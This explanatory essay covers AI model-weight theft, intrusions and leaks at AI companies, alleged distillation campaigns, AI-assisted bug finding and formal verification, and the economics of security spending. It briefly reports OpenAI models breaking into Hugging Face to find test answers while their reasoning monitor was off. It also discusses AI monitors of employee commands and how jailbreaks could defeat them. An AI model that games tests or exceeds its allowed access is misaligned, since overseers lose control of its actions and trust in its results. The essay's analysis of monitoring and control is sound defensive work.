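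These rules hinder research, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. A company can keep its weights in one guarded building and still let many people use them through restricted software, but it can't do this with an idea that its researchers need to discuss. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect strong protection to disrupt daily work more for research secrets than for weights.

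## Have model weights been stolen so far?

Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading AI model's weights. Bengio and colleagues found no documented case up to December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since.

The lack of public reports is weaker evidence against a theft of weights than against a theft of money, because a theft of weights can easily go unnoticed. Suppose someone starts with a 20% estimate that a thief has already copied a leading model, and thinks there is a 25% chance that the public would have heard about such a theft by now. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to about 16%. If the chance of hearing were 99%, as it probably would be after a large theft from an exchange, the estimate should fall to about 0.25%.

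The lack of reported thefts is stronger evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by states. Criminals would probably have to sell the weights or demand a ransom to make money from them, while a state could use a stolen model for years without telling anyone. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on AI companies' defences, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, a security level that should stop gangs and insiders but not states.

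Some less closely guarded models have been stolen or leaked. In October 2022, NovelAI, a small company that sells AI writing and image tools, announced a break-in, and its image models soon circulated online. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but it appeared on file-sharing networks in March 2023. In January 2024, Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of Mistral's older models. All three cases became known because someone posted the files, and a thief who kept them private would have left much less evidence.

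### Break-ins and leaks at AI companies

Even when a company detects an intrusion, it may not tell the public. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied private details about its technology from employees' discussions. *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets*, the New York Times article that revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI, because it believed that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

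According to the US Department of Justice, Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with two technology companies in China. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. The charges did not concern model weights. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. A limit on outgoing data would hardly have slowed Ding, because 2,000 pages of plain text take up only a few megabytes.

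The incident closest to a theft of a leading model happened in April 2026. A group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access. techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, reports that the group guessed where the model was online. It used information about Anthropic's other models that had leaked in a breach at Mercor, a company that makes AI training data. One member also had access through contract work evaluating Anthropic's models.

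The group could use the model, but nothing in these accounts suggests that it copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. The company said it was investigating.

Anthropic accidentally exposed information twice in March 2026, but neither mistake exposed model weights. It misconfigured the system that manages its website, which revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and it published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

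In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), the break-in took less than 12 hours, and Cathedral said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of its reward programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

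Even if the intrusion was as limited as Anthropic says, access to business systems could help a more patient thief. Internal messages can reveal who works with the weights and how those people write to one another. The Binance thieves also began by learning who worked on the exchange's wallets.

That same month, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). If the accusation is true, the device could have captured business plans or research secrets, but not model weights.

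Cathedral's intrusion is the only one of these incidents in which AI agents are known to have broken in, and the people directing them were researchers. (The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were looking for test answers, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*.) The other incidents mostly came from misplaced trust in an employee or contractor, or from a careless setting. This fits RAND's concern about insiders. But the intrusion at OpenAI and Ding's thefts happened before AI agents could do much hacking, so they are weak evidence of what a thief could do with today's agents. The list is also biased towards people who got caught.

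### Copying a model through its answers

A company that wants a rival model's abilities can try distillation instead of stealing the weights. It collects the rival model's answers to many questions or tasks, discards the poor answers and trains its own model on the rest. This works better if the answers include the rival model's written reasoning, because the new model can learn the steps as well as the result.

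Developers often use distillation legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but American companies object when competitors distill their models without permission. As early as 2024, according to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service for programmers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that in February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fake accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 670 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked like those of ordinary heavy users.

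On September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and says they have extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The table gives the main allegations. The entry for Z.AI also draws on Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

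| Company | Period | American models allegedly used | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Reasoning, writing and legal work for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Programming and mathematics for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Programming, customer service and image creation |
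| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning and programming for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 | Programming and agents for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies say the companies got around regional bans through "transfer stations", unofficial services that pass on requests and hide where they come from. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. Software switched to another route whenever an American company blocked one, and none of these methods requires breaking into a computer.

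Some details of the advisory are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, while GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions, and only after the period the agencies give. The advisory's list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. The main accusation could still be true, but these errors make the details harder to accept without the underlying evidence, which the agencies did not publish.

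The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. The Chinese government responded the next day. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry called the accusations baseless and said distillation was common practice. The ministry also said American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. The foreign ministry responded separately but did not address the claims about individual companies or shared subscriptions, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

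American companies have distilled one another's models too. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. His admission supports China's complaint about double standards, but it doesn't refute the claim that Chinese companies evaded bans and used fake accounts.

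A more substantial dispute is over how much the Chinese companies owe to distillation. The agencies call it the core of the companies' development strategy. In *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责，商务部：美方指控于事无凭，于法无据*, 冯 (2026) reports that An Bo, an AI professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, says the public evidence doesn't support that. An points to the companies' own work on getting more from fewer chips.

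The amount of distilled data used in training doesn't show how much it helped, because a small amount of good data can matter a lot. Developers often teach reasoning and programming late in training, with far less text than they use at the start. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of the total, but they could still have a large effect.

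The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's list price of $15 per million output tokens, ten billion tokens would add $150,000, or less than 3%. DeepSeek would have saved more by not having to pay for the research that made the American models' answers worth copying.

### How much ability distillation transfers

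DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 reports scores for both R1 and copies of it, which DeepSeek could measure because it owned the original. DeepSeek used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples and trained smaller open models on them. On a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students, R1 scored 79.8%, a copy with about a twentieth as many weights scored 72.6%, and the smallest copy scored 28.9%. When DeepSeek instead trained the starting model for the 72.6% copy by trial and error, that model scored 47%.

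Distillation can transfer most of a model's ability at a narrow task if the new model is large enough. It works less well for abilities the examples don't cover. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters often thought the copies were as good as ChatGPT, but the training closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that were rare in the examples. The models were much weaker than today's, but a company still can't copy abilities it doesn't think to ask about.

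Outsiders also see less of American models' reasoning than DeepSeek saw of R1's, because American companies usually hide or summarise it. Flaws in their systems can weaken this protection. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers from the security company Xint move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

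The most capable model in the dispute is Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks but trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In a statistical analysis, K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. This is consistent with distillation, but it could also result from training on Claude's answers posted online.

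K3 does not look like a simple copy of Fable 5. Moonshot says K3 is better than Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. K3 also has 2.8 trillion weights, which take a lot of computing to train. The White House says Moonshot bought servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand, probably for training. If so, distillation may have saved Moonshot research and time, but Moonshot still needed chips.

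### Does distillation make theft less attractive?

Distillation probably lowers the motive to steal weights for anyone satisfied with a model somewhat behind the best. An AI company can buy a leading model's answers to train on for a tiny fraction of what that model costs to develop. The company risks blocked accounts and perhaps sanctions, but doesn't have to break into a guarded network. Military researchers can do the same. Lianhe Zaobao's *美安全机构指控六家中国企业未经授权蒸馏美AI模型* cites a Reuters report that Chinese military researchers had trained their own systems on the output of leading American models.

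Criminals have even less reason to steal weights. They can download an open model such as K3 and remove its safeguards, or use someone else's account. LB.ua's *FT* (2026) reports that underground markets sell access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, which would bring the price of a $200-a-month subscription down to $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks the account. Some hackers also break into companies' cloud servers and run their own models there at the victim's expense.

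But outsiders can distil a model only if they can send it questions, and companies keep some of their most capable models for internal use. Outsiders also can't distil dangerous abilities that a public model's safeguards block. A thief with the weights could remove those safeguards, read all of the model's reasoning and produce as many training examples as their computers could handle. A state could therefore gain much more from stealing weights than from distillation. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that China can never get ahead by distilling American models, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

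Better defences against distillation could also make weights more attractive to steal. The US agencies advise AI companies to check customers' identities, look for accounts that run day and night, and give suspected distillers worse answers or quietly switch them to a weaker model. These measures make it harder to copy a model by using its answers, but they don't protect the weights themselves. If they work, rivals will lose a cheap way to catch up, and some may be more willing to pay for a break-in.

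## Does AI help defenders as much as thieves?

Defenders and thieves can use the same AI models to find flaws, but defenders benefit more slowly because they also have to fix the flaws and get people to install the fixes. The offence-defence balance favours offence if the same extra effort helps attackers more than it helps defenders.

### Why offence may lead for some years

Robin Hanson forecasts a few years of cheap hacking, assuming that offence will lead at first. In his Overcoming Bias post, he cites computer security experts who say that holes in an insecure system are much easier to find and use than to patch. He expects many AI companies to have strong hacking tools within a year or two of the post. Firms can use AI to rewrite their software, but the AI has little secure software to learn from, so the work will take time. In the meantime, he expects companies to offer fewer programs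 and to drop many features from the rest.

Immunefi's chief executive expects three to four dangerous years for cryptocurrency, but Immunefi earns money from programmes that reward people for reporting flaws. Hanson does not calculate how long the danger will last. Both forecasts are therefore best treated as informed guesses.

In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier expects AI to favour defenders of new software, but he is less confident about old software. Developers can scan new software before anyone uses it, and fixing a flaw permanently stops every attacker from using it. But an attacker can use one flaw against everyone who runs the program, while fixing it may require several companies to cooperate and every customer to update. Many internet-connected devices have no security team, and some can't be patched at all.

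Defenders gain more from searching for flaws first if thieves would find the same ones. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the defender and the thief each have a 70% chance of finding any one of them. If their searches are independent, the thief has about a 90% chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed. But if both use the same model and it always finds the same seven flaws, the defender can fix all seven and leave the thief nothing to find. Real searches are probably somewhere in between.

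Defenders also have the advantage of knowing what their software is meant to do. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studied logic bugs, in which a program breaks one of its own rules, often without crashing. Balancer's rounding error was one. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code for 21 known bugs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). Reviewing the code, the model found 11 when it had to work out the rules itself and 20 when the researchers told it which rule the code should follow. Naming the exact rule is a big hint, so the real advantage is smaller, but a company that writes down its rules can give its own AI some of the same help.

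That advantage may be shrinking. The newer Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the bugs without being told the rules, compared with five for Opus 4.5. Some of this improvement came from memory, because recent models recognised most of the older bugs. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Mythos 5.2 found five and Opus 4.5 found one.

### Early access for defenders

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by letting the organisations in Project Glasswing use Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, before the public could. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI runs a similar programme for security teams it has vetted.

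Within about a month, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws in one release while testing the model. In an earlier project, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

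Anthropic also used its models to scan open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The table compares figures for May 22, from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, with figures for November 2 from Anthropic (2026).

| Stage | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
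| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November, but the number of unfixed flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458. Over those five months, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws and maintainers fixed 532 more. At that pace, fixing the remaining flaws would take nearly four years even if Anthropic stopped reporting new ones.

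These numbers support Hanson's claim that flaws are easier to find than to patch, though they overstate the danger. Nobody outside Anthropic had checked 3,225 of the reported flaws before maintainers received them, so some may not be real. Maintainers also release some fixes without announcing them, so Anthropic may miss them.

Many of the flaws are less serious than Claude's ratings suggest. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared the ratings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also found that Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 fixed flaws when its dashboard gave 421. VulnCheck sells a competing source of information about flaws, but anyone can check that mismatch. Schneier complains in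 *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security) that Anthropic has released too few details for outsiders to judge its results.

### From a known flaw to an installed fix

Anthropic reported in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. That average probably covers only the flaws they had already fixed, 75 of the 530 serious ones reported. If most flaws took two weeks, maintainers would have fixed far more than 12% of the reports by November.

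People who find flaws usually wait 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that happens sooner. A thief who finds the same flaw has no reason to wait before using it. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people sometimes find the same ones.

A patch protects only the people who install it. Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed once the maintainers release a patch, so its figures don't show how many computers are still exposed.

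Suppose a company installs a patch two weeks after its release, and a thief needs one day to turn the patch into a working exploit. The company is then exposed for 13 days. If the maintainers had used AI to write the patch in one day instead of 14, other thieves would have had less time to find the flaw themselves, but the company would still be exposed for the same 13 days. Most businesses in the UK government survey that Murphy and Stone cite had no policy of installing updates within two weeks.

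For some flaws, one day is a realistic estimate of the time needed to build an exploit. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic turned a known flaw in the Linux kernel into an exploit giving full control of the computer in less than a day, for under $2,000. Companies are slow to install updates partly because they first test whether an update breaks other systems. Schneier thinks AI could shorten this delay by testing updates on a copy of the company's systems.

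AI can also write patches. The US military research agency DARPA held a competition in which seven teams built systems that find, confirm and patch bugs automatically. All seven published their systems, but Chin, Kim and colleagues found that outsiders largely couldn't use them because they depended on the competition's cloud servers, which no longer exist. The researchers adapted the winning system to run elsewhere and used it to find ten new bugs.

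Finding more flaws would not help companies that are already behind on fixing them. In a July 2026 survey of more than 80 senior security leaders in the United States by the security company Echo, 37% chose finding more flaws than they could fix as the biggest barrier to securing the software they get from others. Only 11% planned to spend next on more scanning.

Defenders can also reduce how much code an attacker can reach, which protects them from flaws nobody has found yet. Anthropic used Claude to look for unnecessarily exposed code in 25 open-source projects, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. One was OpenSSH, which people use to log in to computers remotely. In response, its maintainers released a version that stops anyone who has not logged in from reaching about 20% of the code, so a thief would need a login to exploit any flaw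 there.

### Proving that code is safe

If defenders could prove that a program had no flaws of a certain kind, they would not have to find each one before thieves do. Formal verification attempts this with a mathematical proof that the program always obeys a stated rule. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so users don't have to trust the person or AI that wrote it.

Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a verification company.

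Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs and look for crashes. It turned each test into a formal claim that no input up to 64 megabytes could crash the program, then proved the claim, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proofs total about 180 million lines.

Testing can't establish such a claim because there are too many possible inputs. Even a 16-byte input has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 10²² years.

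Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed. It fixed bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*.

The proofs rule out memory errors, which attackers often use to take over a program, but only for programs that run one thread of instructions on RISC-V, a less common type of processor, and only under a simplified model of Linux. They don't cover faulty hardware or code that a program loads from other files while running. The restriction to RISC-V may not last long. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof for a complete program on x86, which is far more widely used.

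A proof also covers only the property someone chose to prove. A payment program proved never to crash can still send money to the wrong account. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the program. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling whole programs "formally verified".

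*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes an experiment that shows the value and limits of a proof. Ten AI agents had written a file compression program and proved that, for files under one gigabyte, decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. Claude then attacked the program with its proofs and documentation removed. After about 105 million test runs, it had found no memory errors in the program's own code. But it found one in the software that runs programs written in the same language, and a way to crash the unverified part of the program that opens ZIP files. A 156-byte file was enough to trigger either bug.

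The cost of proofs is falling quickly. Researchers used an AI tool to verify the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500, according to Inc. Russia. A similar job had taken three specialists five months. At that price, even a small cryptocurrency service could afford to verify some of its code, though it would still need someone able to check that the proof covered the right rule.

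Proofs can also catch mistakes that an AI reviewer overlooks. When Category Labs verified parts of the Monad blockchain, it found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. AI review is still useful without proofs. Axiom describes a flaw in Orchard, a privacy system for the cryptocurrency Zcash, that had survived four years of testing and audits. A security researcher found it with one of Anthropic's models, and no attacker is known to have found it earlier.

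### Protecting systems from deceived staff

Better code would not have stopped most of the largest recent cryptocurrency thefts, because infrastructure compromises accounted for 76% of losses in the first half of 2026. If an employee approves a malicious payment, correctly written software will still send it. Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, found that attackers stole from KelpDAO in April by compromising a system outside the blockchain, while every audited on-chain part of KelpDAO's system behaved exactly as specified.

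In the 2024 post *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed defences better suited to this problem. Shlegeris argues that powerful AI will make it affordable to supervise people much more closely. The post is mainly about insiders at AI companies, but its proposals also apply to outsiders, because most of them first have to take over or imitate an employee's account.

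The first proposal is to have an AI read every command an employee types before the computer runs it. The AI would block very suspicious commands and alert another employee. It would flag less suspicious ones for review without telling the person who typed them. Companies already require a second person to approve some sensitive actions, but nobody has time to check all of them.

Shlegeris's second idea, trust displacement, is to take dangerous powers away from employees and give them to an AI. An employee who needed a server changed would describe the change in English, and the AI would write the commands. This would make it harder for a thief to hide an attack in a command that looks harmless.

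The third idea is to have AI write much more precise permissions, so that each person and program can do only what their work requires. Tools for this exist, but setting them up by hand is so tedious that few companies use the strictest ones. The fourth is to have AI investigate alerts that a security team has no time for. If staff run 100,000 commands a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, people would have to check 100 false alarms daily.

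Companies have tried parts of these ideas, but there is little public evidence on how well the full versions work. OpenAI had an AI monitor for its models' reasoning, but the monitor was not running during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Claude's search for exposed code in OpenSSH is related to tighter permissions, though it changed the program rather than what employees may do.

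The most encouraging example is close to the fourth idea. Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a thief took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The AI could help staff notice that something was wrong even if the bank's software had no flaw to fix. Anthropic does not say how many similar frauds the model missed or how many honest payments it delayed.

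The thieves' use of an internal AI tool at Binance shows a danger in trust displacement. Moving powers from employees to an AI helps only if thieves can't easily trick or take over that AI.

Shlegeris considers jailbreaks (inputs that trick a model into ignoring its rules) a crucial problem. But a spy inside a company might not get enough attempts to succeed, because the company could catch and fire the spy after the first failure. That protection is weaker against an outsider using a stolen account, who can lose the account and try again with another.

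Shlegeris was very unsure whether these measures would greatly reduce security risk overall, but thought they could make it much harder for insiders to take large amounts of data. The measures should therefore do more to protect model weights than small secrets, especially if the company also limits outgoing data. An exchange needs the AI to act faster, because thieves can move most of its money in minutes.

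### Who gets the benefit

Organisations that can pay people to fix their software gain the most from AI that finds flaws. Companies using Claude Security, a code-scanning tool sold by Anthropic, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. Anthropic says progress on open-source software has been slower largely because it relies on volunteers, some of whom asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

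Giving poorer projects free access to AI only partly closes the gap. A fund announced in August 2026 offers open-source projects credits to use AI models, but The Next Web points out that credits help only projects that already have people to do the work.

Small organisations can still benefit when others fix the software they use. If Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, a small business with automatic updates gets the same protection as a bank. It gains much less if it depends on an old program that its maker no longer updates, or on custom software that nobody on its staff understands. Thieves can use AI to search those programs for flaws, and may target them more often as popular software becomes harder to attack.

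Early access to strong models also loses its value as similar models become widely available. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* (Schneier on Security), Schneier argues that having AI companies watch for malicious users would give defenders a few months at best, because people can run open models without supervision. Large firms may be able to fix their most serious flaws in that time, but a business that takes years to replace an old system would still be using it when thieves had AI good enough to break in.

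## Does easier theft make it rational to spend more on security?

It makes sense to spend more on security only if each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of loss. Easier theft raises the expected loss, which is a reason to spend more. But if attackers improve faster than defences, each dollar also prevents less theft, which weakens the case for spending. So the hopeful argument, that spending will rise as theft gets easier, holds only if the extra security is still worth buying.

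### The Gordon-Loeb model

Economists usually start from a model that Gordon and Loeb (2002) set out in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm already has some security and has to decide how much to add. If it adds nothing, an attack succeeds with probability v and costs the firm L. The firm can spend an extra sum z, and a measures how effective that spending is. In the simplest version, the spending lowers the chance of a breach to

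v / (az + 1).

Spending 1/a dollars on security halves the chance of a breach. If a is 0.00001, that is $100,000. A second $100,000 helps less, because it only lowers the chance from a half to a third of its starting value.

The firm wants its expected loss and its spending to add up to as little as possible:

vL / (az + 1) + z.

It should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar. That happens when (az + 1)² = vaL, so the best spending is

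z = (√(vaL) − 1) / a.

If vaL is 1 or less, the firm should add nothing, because even the first dollar would not pay for itself.

Suppose a firm has a 50% chance of losing $10 million, and a is 0.00001. Its expected loss is $5 million, and it does best by spending about $607,000 more on security. This cuts the chance of a breach to 7.1% and the expected loss to $707,000. Spending another $100,000 would reduce the expected loss by only about $88,000, so it is rational for the firm to accept the remaining risk.

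Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad classes of formula, including this one, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. In the example, it is 12%.

### Putting AI into the model

Gordon and Loeb did not have AI attackers in mind, so applying their formula to AI is only an illustration, and the figures here are invented.

AI is most likely to raise spending at firms that thieves used to ignore. Gordon and Loeb multiply the loss by the chance that anyone attacks, which they assume the firm can't change. Suppose a company could lose $1 million and has the same v and a as before. If it has a 10% chance of being attacked, its expected loss is $50,000 and the best extra spending is zero. Some of the lasting apathy that Manheim predicts could therefore be reasonable. If cheap AI attackers raise the chance of an attack to 80%, the expected loss rises to $400,000 and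 the company should spend $100,000. That would halve the expected loss to $200,000, which is still four times the original $50,000.

AI could also make defences less effective, for example by finding ways around each new barrier. The table uses the same firm, with $10 million at stake, and changes only a.

| a | Cost of halving the chance of a breach | Best extra spending | Remaining chance of a breach | Remaining expected loss |
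|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | $10,000 | $214,000 | 2.2% | $224,000 |
| 0.00001 | $100,000 | $607,000 | 7.1% | $707,000 |
| 0.000001 | $1 million | $1.24 million | 22% | $2.24 million |
| 0.00000025 | $4 million | $472,000 | 45% | $4.47 million |
| 0.0000002 | $5 million | None | 50% | $5 million |

If AI makes each dollar of security less effective, lowering a from 0.00001 to 0.000001, the firm should double its spending to $1.24 million, but its expected loss still triples. If a falls to 0.00000025, the firm should spend only $472,000, because halving the risk would take $4 million. At 0.0000002, extra security isn't worth buying.

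The top row shows what could happen if AI helped the defender instead, perhaps by making it cheap to prove that code is safe. Spending and the expected loss are both about two-thirds lower than in the original example. A security budget can therefore shrink because defence has become cheaper or because it has become too ineffective to be worth buying.

A firm that expects better tools soon may also have a reason to wait. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the model to several periods and shows how an expected change in technology can lower the best level of spending. The cost of proving code correct is falling so quickly that a firm might save a lot by waiting a year to do it, as long as it suffers no theft in the meantime.

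A firm's own AI can also change how much security it needs. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) derives a similar square-root formula for firms that deploy AI. The firm should spend more on defence per unit of AI when the AI is more capable or the possible loss is larger. Below a certain level of capability and loss, it should spend nothing.

In newer models of stronger attackers, too, spending and losses can rise together. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) assumes that an attacker's AI both strengthens attacks and weakens the defences a target has already deployed. If attacks become twice as strong and defences half as effective, the chance of a breach doubles, even for a defender who adjusts spending perfectly.

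Baksy and Caratelli (2026), in *Cyber Risk in General Equilibrium*, fitted a model to the US economy in which attackers choose among firms of different sizes. When they made attackers five times as powerful, firms spent more on security, but the share of firms under attack still rose by about 13%. When they instead made it five times easier for attackers to reach firms, security spending changed by a similar amount, but the share under attack rose almost eightfold. The second change, which hit small and medium-sized firms as well as large ones, is closer to what cheap AI searches could do to targets that attackers used to ignore.

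### Thieves who can be put off

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the firm's security has no effect on whether anyone attacks. But a thief who wants a profit might give up on a well-protected target, which makes security more valuable up to a point.

Suppose the thief would gain the whole $10 million that the firm would lose, knows how good the firm's security is, and has to spend $2 million on the attack. The thief stays away if the chance of success is below 20%. With a at 0.00001, the firm can reduce the chance to that level for $150,000, and it then loses nothing to theft. If AI cuts the attack cost to $500,000, the firm has to get the chance below 5%, which costs $900,000 and is still worthwhile. If the attack cost falls to $200,000, keeping the thief away would cost $2.4 million. The firm does better by going back to spending $607,000 and accepting a 7.1% risk of theft. Its security spending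 and expected loss then total $1.31 million.

As attacks get cheaper, the best level of security spending first rises sixfold and then falls by a third. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) modelled a rational attacker and also found that the best level can jump suddenly, including from spending everything worthwhile to spending nothing. In that model, the best level could equal the entire potential loss.

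### Security that comes in large pieces

Even without a rational attacker, the best amount to spend on some kinds of security is more than 37% of the expected loss. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson started with threats that a firm can remove completely for a fixed sum, then adjusted the formula to satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions. The best spending came close to 50% of the expected loss, and close to 100% when Willemson relaxed one technical assumption about how smoothly the chance of a breach falls as spending rises. However, *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, notes that mathematicians have extended the 37% limit to many more formulas. The limit is therefore a useful rule of thumb, but a firm can't rely on it without knowing how its own security improves with spending.

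The limit also assumes that new security has no fixed cost. Suppose the firm in the main example has to pay $3 million for a guarded building before any other spending helps. It should then spend $3.6 million in total, or 72% of the expected loss. If the building costs $4 million, the firm should spend nothing, because the protection would save it only $3.7 million. Protecting model weights against the most capable states involves a large initial cost of this kind. An AI company could therefore spend very little on it for years, and then have a good reason to spend a great deal at once.

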